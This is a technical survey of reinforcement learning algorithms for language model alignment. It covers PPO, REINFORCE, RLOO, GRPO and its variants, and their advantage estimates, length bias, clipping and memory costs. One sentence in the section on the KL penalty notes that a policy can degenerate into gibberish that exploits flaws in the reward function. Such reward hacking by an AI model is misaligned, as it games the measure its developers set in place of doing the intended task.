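# Choosing reinforcement learning algorithms for language model alignment by the properties of the task

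## Language model training as a reinforcement learning problem

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. Alignment, or post-training, is the further training that turns such a model into an assistant, a problem solver or an agent that behaves as its developers want. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a number called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that earned more. Which of the many reinforcement learning algorithms suits a task depends on the feedback available and on how hard it is to earn any reward.

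### From pretraining to feedback

Language models are first pretrained to predict text from a large collection of documents, which for Meta's Llama 3 contained more than 15 trillion tokens. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, call this method self-supervised because the right answers come from the text itself and nobody has to label it. A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which the model may follow with the same question about Germany. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token, using the same loss function as in pretraining.

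Imitation trains a model to predict each word, but Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that predicting words well is only an indirect proxy for being helpful or truthful over a whole response. Fine-tuning also differs from use because the model learns to predict each token after correct text, but in use it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes.

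The model therefore goes through a further stage of training, in which it learns from judgements of complete responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The other suggests saying that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. A labeller marks the polite response as better. Developers train a reward model on many such preference pairs, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In mathematics or programming, a verifier (a program that checks the answer) can replace the reward model.

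The proportions vary a good deal between models. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach later models followed, used about 10,000 fine-tuning examples, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, a 2024 open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million fine-tuning examples, about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

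"Alignment" has a wide and a narrow meaning. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, use it interchangeably with "post-training", for any training that gives a pretrained model a specific capability. Zeng and colleagues define the alignment problem by "human values, ethical principles, and intended use cases". Training that only raises scores on competition mathematics is alignment in the wide sense but hardly in the narrow one. The difference matters because most experiments comparing algorithms use mathematics and tool-use tasks, and it is an open question how far their results hold for refusal, honesty or tone.

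### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. An agent in some state takes an action, a transition rule produces the next state, and a reward function scores what happened. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Sun and van der Schaar fit text generation into this scheme as follows:

- The state is the text so far, prompt included.
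- The action is the next token, which the model picks from its vocabulary (128,000 tokens for Llama 3).
- The transition is concatenation: the new token joins the end of the text. This rule is deterministic, and everyone knows it in advance.
- The policy is the language model itself.
- The reward is missing, and somebody has to supply it.

In the state "The color of the sky", the action "is" leads to the state "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" then completes the sentence. Generation stops when the model outputs a special end token or the response reaches a length limit. A complete response sampled from the policy is called a rollout.

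In Atari games and robotics, the score or goal is clear, but the program has to learn how the world responds to its actions. For text, that response is trivial and the reward is the hard part. Sun and van der Schaar argue that this is also true of mathematics. A rule can check a final answer, but in their view the reward still depends on data because there is no oracle to judge correctness.

A decision process also has a discount factor, γ, which shrinks later rewards when it is below 1. A correct response of 300 tokens is then worth more than one of 300,000, while at γ = 1 both are worth the same. Lambert reports that virtually all training on human feedback uses γ = 1, and that discounting may matter again for agents that take a sequence of real steps.

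Training can also be modeled more coarsely, as a bandit problem, in which the whole response is one action that earns one reward. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues for this formulation because a reward model scores only the finished response, so the tokens before the end carry no meaningful reward of their own. Each token also leads to exactly one next state, so there are no transition dynamics to learn. A training method can therefore ignore the states between the prompt and the finished response.

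*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues, by contrast, that treating a whole response as one action ignores the fact that models write token by token. Treating each token as an action allows rewards to be assigned to particular tokens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a supporting observation about control tasks. When a method treats a trajectory's reward as the sum of the rewards for its steps, steps that often occur in preferred trajectories come to earn high rewards. The learner then gets guidance during the trajectory, which the single-action view cannot provide directly.

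Mathematically the two pictures are compatible. The probability of a response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so raising one is the same as raising the other. Preference data also fits both views. *From r to Q* (2024) treats the two responses in a pair as two paths that start from the same prompt. The disagreement is over credit assignment, which means working out which decisions caused the outcome. One side thinks it is worth estimating how well a response is going partway through, while the other accepts giving every token an equal share of the credit.

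The single-action argument is weaker when a model acts on something outside itself, such as a web page or a program. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent's task as a series of turns, where the action is everything the model writes in one turn. The web page or program then returns a result, which may vary between attempts and may reveal only part of the situation, so the transitions are no longer deterministic or known.

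### The objective and its penalty

The usual training objective is the same in either picture:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt from a dataset 𝒟, *y* is a response that the policy π generates, and *r(x, y)* is its reward. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over prompts and responses. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

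$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model would rarely write. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a large β keeps the policy near its starting point and a small one gives it more freedom to increase reward. Developers include the penalty because the reward is usually an imperfect measure of what they want. Srivastava and Aggarwal warn that a policy can degenerate into producing gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward function.

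The objective has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues take from the theory of human choice:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and *Z(x)* rescales the results so that they sum to one. The formula follows from dividing the objective by −β and collecting the logarithms, which gives the KL divergence between π and the formula's right-hand side, plus a constant. Maximizing the objective therefore means minimizing this divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal.

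A smaller β lets the best policy move further from the reference model to gain reward. Suppose the reference model answers rudely with probability 0.9 and politely with probability 0.1, and the reward is 0 for a rude answer and 1 for a polite one. The best policy is then polite 23% of the time at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. If the reference model gave the polite answer a probability of exactly zero, no setting of β would produce it.

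Nobody can compute this policy for a real language model, because *Z(x)* is a sum over every possible response, so training algorithms have to approximate it from samples or stored examples. Some developers drop the penalty. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removes it and loosens another limit on updates to encourage broader exploration.

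### Where the responses come from

Training is online when the model generates new responses as it trains, and offline when developers collected all the responses beforehand. On-policy training uses rollouts of the current policy, while off-policy training uses rollouts of an older version or of a different model.

Lambert warns that "on-policy" has a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, used in reinforcement learning, the current version of the model must have produced the data. In the loose sense, common in work on preference data, the same model need only have produced it at some earlier point, such as just before preference training began. A stored dataset of the model's own responses is therefore on-policy in the loose sense, but becomes more off-policy in the strict sense with every update.

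Online training is rarely strictly on-policy. Generating text is slow, so many systems generate and train at the same time on separate processors. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the resulting lag as the off-policy distance, which is the number of training steps between the model version that wrote a response and the version learning from it. The lag arises when the generating machines load new weights only every few steps, and because exporting weights, writing responses and waiting in a queue take time. Lambert notes that even with identical weights, the generation and training software can compute slightly different probabilities.

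### No algorithm for every task

Sun and van der Schaar argue that no reinforcement learning algorithm performs best on every task, and that the choice should depend on the task's properties and the available resources. They support this with a table of well-known tasks and the algorithms that have succeeded on them, shown here without its columns on states and actions.

| Task | Reward | Algorithms | Transitions known? |
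|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games with frequent points | Dense | DQN | No |
| Atari games that need exploration | Sparse | Curiosity-driven methods | No |
| Board games | Sparse | Tree search, self-play | Yes |
| Dota 2 | Mixed | PPO | No |
| Robots reaching a set goal | Sparse | Hindsight experience replay | No |
| Robot locomotion | Dense | SAC, TD3, TD7 | No |
| Language model reasoning | Sparse | GRPO | Yes |
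| Language models, human feedback | Noisy, sparse | PPO, DPO, REINFORCE | Yes |

Of the algorithms in the last two rows, PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO learn from scored rollouts, while DPO learns directly from preference pairs.

The table records which algorithms have been used for which tasks. Sun and van der Schaar did not compare several algorithms on the same task, so it cannot show that GRPO suits reasoning better than PPO would. The two language model rows have the same states, actions and transitions and differ only in how noisy the reward is. That noise could explain the different algorithms, but fashion and timing could explain them equally well, since GRPO is several years newer than PPO. PPO also appears both for a video game with unknown dynamics and for human feedback, so even within the table, a task's properties and its algorithm are only loosely related.

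Lambert is more sceptical about how much the choice of algorithm matters, at least among DPO and its many variants, and thinks the starting model and the data matter far more there.

### Four properties of a task

States, actions and transitions are much the same for all single-response language tasks, so they do little to distinguish one task from another. Four other properties vary a great deal between tasks.

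The feedback available for training may be a comparison between two responses, a score, a pass or fail from a verifier, or the token probabilities of a stronger model. The type of feedback limits which algorithms the developers can use. The reliability of the feedback is how closely it matches what the developers want. A labeller may prefer the longer answer to the better one, and a checker may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format.

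The rarity of success is measured by the share of the current policy's rollouts that obtain the reward, and a reward is sparse when that share is small. The horizon is the number of decisions the policy makes before the outcome is known. Papers often merge the two, which *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticizes because a delayed reward can still arrive very often. For example, a model that writes 500 polite tokens and nearly always earns a good score has a long horizon, counted in tokens, but its reward is not sparse. If the model must instead guess a six-digit code in one go, the horizon is one and the reward is extremely sparse.

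Inconsistent definitions add to the confusion. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines the density of a reward as the fraction of all transitions whose reward exceeds the base amount, and calls a reward sparse when this fraction is far below one. By this definition, any task that scores only finished responses has a sparse reward, even if every response scores well. This may be why Sun and van der Schaar list human feedback under sparse rewards while Zhang, who is counting something different, calls the same kind of score dense.

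*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates the effects of rare success and a long horizon in a model simple enough to solve analytically. An agent chooses a series of movements, and nearly all of its reward depends on whether it ends up close to a target. A smaller target makes success rarer, while more movements make the horizon longer. Under REINFORCE, learning time grew exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions and rose steeply with the agent's initial distance from the target, but it hardly changed with the number of movements. A longer horizon only added a later phase in which the agent, already reaching the target, straightened its path.

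The result shows that the rarity of success and the length of the horizon can have quite different effects, but it probably understates the difficulty of long horizons. The equations follow the average update and so leave out sampling noise, which is one of the main things that could make it hard to tell which decisions in a long series mattered. The agent also chooses all its movements in advance, and Vastola and Rajan scale its starting behaviour so that extra movements do not spread its endpoint more widely. In many real tasks, extra steps do make success rarer. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a single error means failure, it succeeds in 63% of nine-step tasks and in fewer than 4% of 64-step tasks.

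### Three example tasks

A chat assistant's tone and refusals are a typical case of learning by comparison. The assistant could tell a panicking speaker to stop overthinking, or it could sympathise and suggest one practice run. It could answer a borderline medical question or decline. No program can check which response is better, so labellers or another model compare them, and the feedback is only as reliable as those judges. Success is not rare, because a reward model gives every response some score. The horizon is one decision if each response counts as a decision, or about 500 if each token does.

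Mathematics with checkable answers differs in almost every respect. A program compares the final answer with a known solution and returns pass or fail, which is far more reliable than an opinion about tone. The success rate depends on the problem and the model. According to Zhang's figures, responses range from about 500 tokens for school problems to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems, and all the tokens in a response share a single pass-or-fail result.

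The third task is planning a trip, which Wu and colleagues tested with TravelPlanner. An agent receives a request with a budget and personal preferences, uses six tools to search for flights, accommodation and so on, and writes an itinerary. The agent succeeds only if the itinerary satisfies every stated constraint and every commonsense rule. Before a program checks the itinerary, another model converts it into a structured form, so the result also depends on that conversion. The successful runs that Wu and colleagues collected from a stronger model averaged 9.2 tool calls and 10,300 tokens.

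TravelPlanner also shows that how rare success is depends on both the task and the policy. Wu and colleagues tested models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, the models succeeded on 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.1% of trips. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,198 successful runs, they succeeded on 6.9%, 12.2% and 19.7%. During reinforcement learning, the agent made eight attempts at each request. If all requests were equally hard, the untuned 7-billion-parameter model would have about a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and the fine-tuned one about an 83% chance.

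## Policy-gradient algorithms and how they estimate advantage

PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO all raise the probability of rollouts that earned more reward than expected and lower the probability of those that earned less. They differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward, which largely determines how much memory and how many rollouts they need.

### The REINFORCE gradient

A policy-gradient algorithm moves the model's parameters θ (the billions of numbers inside the network) in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. For a single prompt *x*, the average reward is a sum over all possible responses:

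$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient is the same sum with ∇π in place of π. This sum has far too many terms to compute, but the identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns it into an average over responses that the policy itself writes:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

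REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples one response, collects its reward and changes the model's parameters in proportion to the reward times ∇log π, the direction that makes that response more likely. It doesn't need the reward's gradient, so a program's pass-or-fail result works as well as a smooth score.

The estimate is correct on average but can be extremely noisy. Suppose a toy model has one parameter and two answers, each with probability one half, and the wrong answer earns 10 points while the right one earns 11. In the usual logistic form, ∇log π is +0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one, so an update is either +5.5 or −5. The true gradient is their average, +0.25, but each update is at least 20 times that size, and half of them point the wrong way. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from both rewards makes every update exactly +0.25.

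The subtraction leaves the average unchanged because the probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b \sum_{y} \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The proof requires the baseline *b* to be independent of the response it applies to. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a token-by-token version in which the baseline for a token may depend on everything written before it, so a model that predicts the reward from a half-finished response is also a valid baseline. The baseline is usually meant to approximate the expected reward. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that using the expected reward minimises the variance under suitable conditions. The advantage is the reward minus this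 baseline.

### Where the baseline comes from

PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from each partial response. Tokens in the same response can then have different advantages. PPO computes these with generalised advantage estimation, which mixes the critic's predictions with the actual reward. A setting called λ controls the mixture. At λ = 1, the actual reward counts in full. Lower values partly replace it with the critic's predictions, which reduces noise but introduces bias whenever the critic is wrong.

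The other algorithms have no critic. The simplest baseline, which *Back to Basics* uses with plain REINFORCE, is the moving average of all rewards so far in training. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples *G* responses to each prompt and compares each with the mean reward of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Leaving out the response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of it, as the proof requires.

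GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also samples a group. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the response receives this same advantage. *REINFORCE++* (2025) computes the mean and standard deviation over the whole training batch, which may hold around a thousand rollouts for many different prompts. Any one rollout hardly affects these statistics, so including a response's own reward adds almost no bias.

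Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets two answers right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The group's mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Under RLOO, the baseline for each answer is the mean reward of the other seven, which is 1/7 for a right answer and 2/7 for a wrong one.

| Advantage | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
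| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| Group mean, no division | +0.75 | −0.25 |

For this one problem, the three methods differ only in the size of the step. In every row, the advantage of a right answer is three times as large as that of a wrong one and has the opposite sign, and the eight advantages sum to zero. RLOO's values are exactly 8/7 of those in the last row. Gong and colleagues describe this difference as a bias, because including a response's own reward in the mean shrinks the expected gradient to (*G* − 1)/*G* of its true value. A slightly higher learning rate compensates for this.

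With batch statistics, the advantage depends on the other prompts in the batch. If half of all rollouts succeed, the batch mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a right answer gets an advantage of +1 and a wrong one gets −1, regardless of how hard the problem was. With a critic, the advantage can change within a response. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.25 at the start of a wrong answer and 0.05 after a bad step. At λ = 1, the early tokens would get an advantage of −0.25 and the later ones −0.05.

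### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division changes how much each prompt counts relative to other prompts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the effect exactly for right-or-wrong rewards. If *k* of *G* answers are right, the update from that prompt is

$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

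where *s̄*₊ and *s̄*₋ are the average ∇log π of the right and wrong answers. Without the division, the multiplier is σ² instead of σ. For a group of eight, an even split gives σ = 0.5 and a single success gives σ = 0.33. A prompt with one success therefore pushes 66% as hard as an evenly split one under GRPO, but only 44% as hard without the division.

Two descriptions of GRPO seem to contradict each other. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones, while *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) says that prompts of middling difficulty get the most weight. A lone right answer among eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 in an even split, but the seven wrong answers have small advantages, so the prompt has less total weight in the update. GRPO therefore still learns most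 from evenly split prompts, though dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards narrows the gap. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the prompt, with or without this division. DAPO, a GRPO variant, replaces such groups with new ones.

With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes GRPO's objective from the average success rate *p* over prompts to the average of 2 arcsin √*p*. A small improvement on a prompt that the model solves 5% or 95% of the time then counts about 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on one that it solves half the time.

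Bay and Yearick estimated how much this matters using 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With very large groups, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated training run with the common group size of eight, they supplied 14.3% without it and 17.0% with it. The hardest quarter of the prompts in that run reached a success rate of 0.88 without the division and 0.99 with it. But each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so learning on one prompt could not help or harm another. It is unclear whether a language model would benefit in the same way.

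Whether the extra weight helps depends on the task. If a model already declines 95% of dangerous requests, its developers may want to concentrate on the remaining failures. When the task is to improve tone, dividing by the standard deviation could do harm. If a reward model gives half of a group of responses 0.70 and the other half 0.71, GRPO assigns advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if half had failed completely and half had succeeded, even though the difference may be only noise.

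### Length bias and Dr. GRPO

The original GRPO loss also divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. In the eight-answer example, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, which is a penalty of 0.0029 per token over 200 tokens but only 0.00029 over 2,000. The loss therefore favours long responses among wrong answers. Among right answers it favours short ones, because they get more reinforcement per token. With a reward model instead of a verifier, the loss would still favour long responses among those that score below their group's average.

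Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may partly explain why responses grew steadily longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model. Many people took this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), the fix Liu and colleagues propose, removes the division by standard deviation and divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of by each response's length.

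One experiment compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each on competition mathematics and testing it on five benchmarks. With both algorithms, responses grew longer as reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had slowed, while under Dr. GRPO they levelled off and wrong answers became much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. The experiment changes both normalisations together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the length normalisation. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides some separate evidence. It found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it learned from right and wrong responses than when it learned from right ones alone.

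The bias also occurs in PPO implementations. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source ones they examined, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text has a fixed length and the division is harmless. Two training runs called PPO may therefore optimise different things. As a rule of thumb, *What Broke & Why* recommends switching to Dr. GRPO when responses keep getting longer but accuracy doesn't keep improving.

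### The probability ratio and clipping

To get more out of each batch of responses, trainers often split it into parts and make several updates from it. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO and GRPO correct for this with a probability ratio for each token:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here π_old is the policy that wrote the response. A token that has since become twice as likely counts double, because the current policy would write it twice as often. Large ratios can cause violent updates, so PPO maximises a clipped version:

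$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability is more than 20% higher than under the old policy if its advantage is positive, or more than 20% lower if its advantage is negative. The minimum in the objective limits changes only in these directions, so the gradient can still raise the probability of a positive-advantage token that has become less likely.

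GRPO took its clipped loss from PPO, but *OR Else* (2026) points out that the loss and the advantage estimate are separate choices. A developer could combine RLOO's advantages with PPO's clipped loss, or GRPO's advantages with a different loss.

Correcting each token separately is only an approximation. The exact correction for a token also accounts for how the probability of the preceding text has changed, so it multiplies all the ratios up to that point. Zhou and colleagues explain that the variance of this product grows exponentially with length. If every token in a 500-token response has become 1% more likely, the product is about 145. Using the single-token ratio avoids this growth but introduces some bias, which stays small when the learning rate is low and each batch is used for only a few updates.

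GSPO (group sequence policy optimization, 2025) uses one ratio for the whole response. The reward belongs to the response as a whole, and the ratio at each position rests on a single sampled token, so token-by-token correction adds noise that builds up over a long text. GSPO multiplies the token ratios together and takes the root that corresponds to the number of tokens:

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

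In the 500-token example, the result is 1.01, compared with 145 for the plain product. Clipping then applies to entire responses, so either all of a response's tokens contribute or none do. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already used a whole-response ratio in the GRPO objective, but without the root, so "GRPO" doesn't always refer to the same formula.

CISPO, which MiniMax introduced with its M1 model in 2025, keeps tokens in the update that PPO would drop. PPO drops a token when the ratio of its new probability to its old one is outside the limit. This affects rare tokens most because their ratios can grow more. A token that goes from 1% to 3% has a ratio of 3, while a token that starts at 90% can't exceed a ratio of about 1.11. The rare tokens may include the words with which a model begins to check or correct its own reasoning. CISPO caps the ratio, treats the capped value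 as a fixed weight and multiplies it by the advantage and ∇log π, so these tokens still contribute to the update, but with a limited weight.

The probability ratio and clipping matter more when the policy moves further between sampling and updating. In the *Back to Basics* experiments, with two updates per batch, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and training without it went slightly better, if anything. The ratio matters more in systems that generate and train at the same time, where the responses may come from a policy several versions old.

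### Memory and sampling costs

| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Rollouts needed per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference model, reward model | 1 |
| REINFORCE with moving average | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 1 |
| REINFORCE++ | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 1 |
| RLOO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 2 or more |
| GRPO, Dr. GRPO, GSPO, CISPO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 2 or more, often 8 to 64 |

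A verifier replaces the reward model, and dropping the KL penalty removes the need for a reference model. Liu and colleagues recommend dropping the penalty when a rule checks the answers, because a rule, unlike a reward model, stays equally accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point. This argument doesn't apply to tone or helpfulness, where the reward comes from a learned model.

PPO's critic is usually as large as the policy, and it needs more memory than a frozen network of the same size because the trainer also stores its gradients and optimiser state. With the common Adam optimiser, a network in training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, against 2 for a frozen one. If the policy, critic, reward model and reference model each have 7 billion parameters, PPO needs about 250 GB, not counting memory for the text itself. Removing the critic reduces this to about 140 GB. Using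 a verifier and no KL penalty removes the two frozen networks, which leaves about 224 GB with the critic and 112 GB without it.

The critic-free group methods need multiple rollouts per prompt instead. *Back to Basics* ran RLOO with two or four, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64. Zhou and colleagues consider sampling far less resource-intensive than training a critic. That is plausible for short answers, but less obvious for an agent that spends minutes on tool calls in each attempt.

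### When a prompt allows only one attempt

Some tasks allow only one attempt. A user in a live conversation reacts to the one reply they see, and an agent can't unsend an email to try other versions. Group methods can't estimate an advantage from a single response. In GRPO, the group mean equals the response's own reward and the standard deviation is zero, so the advantage is zero divided by zero. RLOO has no other responses to average for its baseline.

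The remaining options are a critic, a moving average and batch statistics. A critic can estimate the expected reward for a new prompt if it has been trained on enough similar ones. The other two don't depend on the prompt. If the average reward is 0.5, the model gets an advantage of +0.5 for answering a trivial request well and −0.5 for failing at something nearly impossible. This doesn't bias the gradient, but it leaves noise that a better baseline could remove. In *Back to Basics*, RLOO reached higher rewards than REINFORCE with a moving average, but it also trained on more rollouts per prompt.

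A simulator can remove the restriction. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) replaced PPO's critic with a group-based estimate on standard reinforcement learning benchmarks, where many copies of the environment can run in parallel. It matched or exceeded PPO. Developers could also train an assistant against simulated users, but the result would depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

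### The argument that PPO's machinery is unnecessary

*Back to Basics* argues that language models have little need for PPO's critic and clipping, which come from games and robotics, where a policy starts from random parameters and one bad update can ruin it. A pretrained and fine-tuned model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible continuations. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first token of a response, and the top 16 had more than 90%. If gradients already vary little, there is no reason to accept a critic's bias to reduce the variance further.

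In the paper's PPO experiments on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, reward was highest at λ = 1, the setting with the most variance and the least bias, and fell steadily as λ decreased. Plain REINFORCE-style training also beat PPO on summaries and dialogue, as judged by GPT-4.

These results hold when the starting model is strong, the policy stays close to the one that wrote the responses, and the responses are short. On the dialogue task, average response length ranged from 16 tokens under PPO to 104 under DPO. Length matters because the variance of ∇log π for a response is the sum of the variances of its tokens. At the same uncertainty per token, a 10,000-token response has 100 times the variance of a 100-token one. So the argument is most convincing for tasks with short replies, such as tone and refusals, and weaker for long reasoning or agent tasks.

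The PPO runs may also have been poor. Their answers averaged 16 tokens, which suggests that something had gone wrong, and the learning-rate search covered two values for PPO but three for RLOO. RLOO also outperformed a moving-average baseline, which suggests that variance still matters somewhat, even in this setting.

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, offer another explanation of why training works without a critic. When the trainer computes the gradient, information about later tokens flows back to earlier positions through attention, which lets the model use preceding text. They show that in a simplified model with continuous actions, this signal equals, on average, the slope of the expected future reward, the kind of information a critic would otherwise supply. The equality is only approximate for language models because their tokens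 are discrete. The error bound is small when the model is nearly certain of each next token, but errors from later positions add up, so confident models and short responses are the favourable case here too.

### GRPO's gradient as a U-statistic

Zhou and colleagues defend the group mean without assuming that variance is low. They show that the gradient from one prompt is an average over all pairs of responses:

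$$\hat{g} = \binom{G}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_i) - \nabla \log \pi(y_j)\big)\,(r_i - r_j)$$

Statisticians call an average of this form a U-statistic, and its theory goes back to the 1940s. The eight answers in the example form 28 pairs. The 12 pairs with one right and one wrong answer push the model towards the right answer, and the other 16 contribute nothing.

The theory splits the error of this estimate into two uncorrelated parts. One is exactly the error of an ideal algorithm that uses the true expected reward for the prompt, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/*G*. The other comes from using a sample mean instead, and it shrinks roughly as 1/*G*². With large enough groups, the group mean is therefore as good as the true expected reward. Zhou and colleagues measured the errors on 500 arithmetic questions with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. At eight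 responses per question, the group method's error was already close to the ideal algorithm's, and at 32 the two were nearly indistinguishable.

The main result covers a simplified GRPO with bounded rewards, rollouts from the current policy, no division by the standard deviation and no KL penalty. An extension adds the omitted features back, but its error bounds require every response to keep some minimum probability and become useless as that minimum approaches zero.

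The ideal algorithm in the comparison also uses only the prompt. PPO's critic uses the partial response as well, so in a long task it could learn that a particular step ruined the attempt. The theorem doesn't rule out a good critic of this kind beating GRPO.

The expected reward is the best prompt-only baseline only if the squared length of ∇log π is uncorrelated with the reward. This assumption can fail badly. Suppose the earlier toy model gives the right answer 95% of the time, with rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Subtracting the expected reward of 0.95 then makes the variance about 320 times larger than using no baseline, because the rare wrong answer has a much longer gradient and now receives nearly all the weight. Real models seem to behave better. In the arithmetic test, the group baseline had a smaller error than no baseline at every group size.

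The results about the final policy also assume that the gradient is large wherever the policy is far from the best one. This assumption fails when a model almost never solves a problem, because its policy is far from the best one but it receives almost no gradient.

The same analysis leads to a formula for the group size. Gong and colleagues give the exact error for *B* prompts with *G* responses each:

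$$\text{error} = \frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG(G-1)}$$

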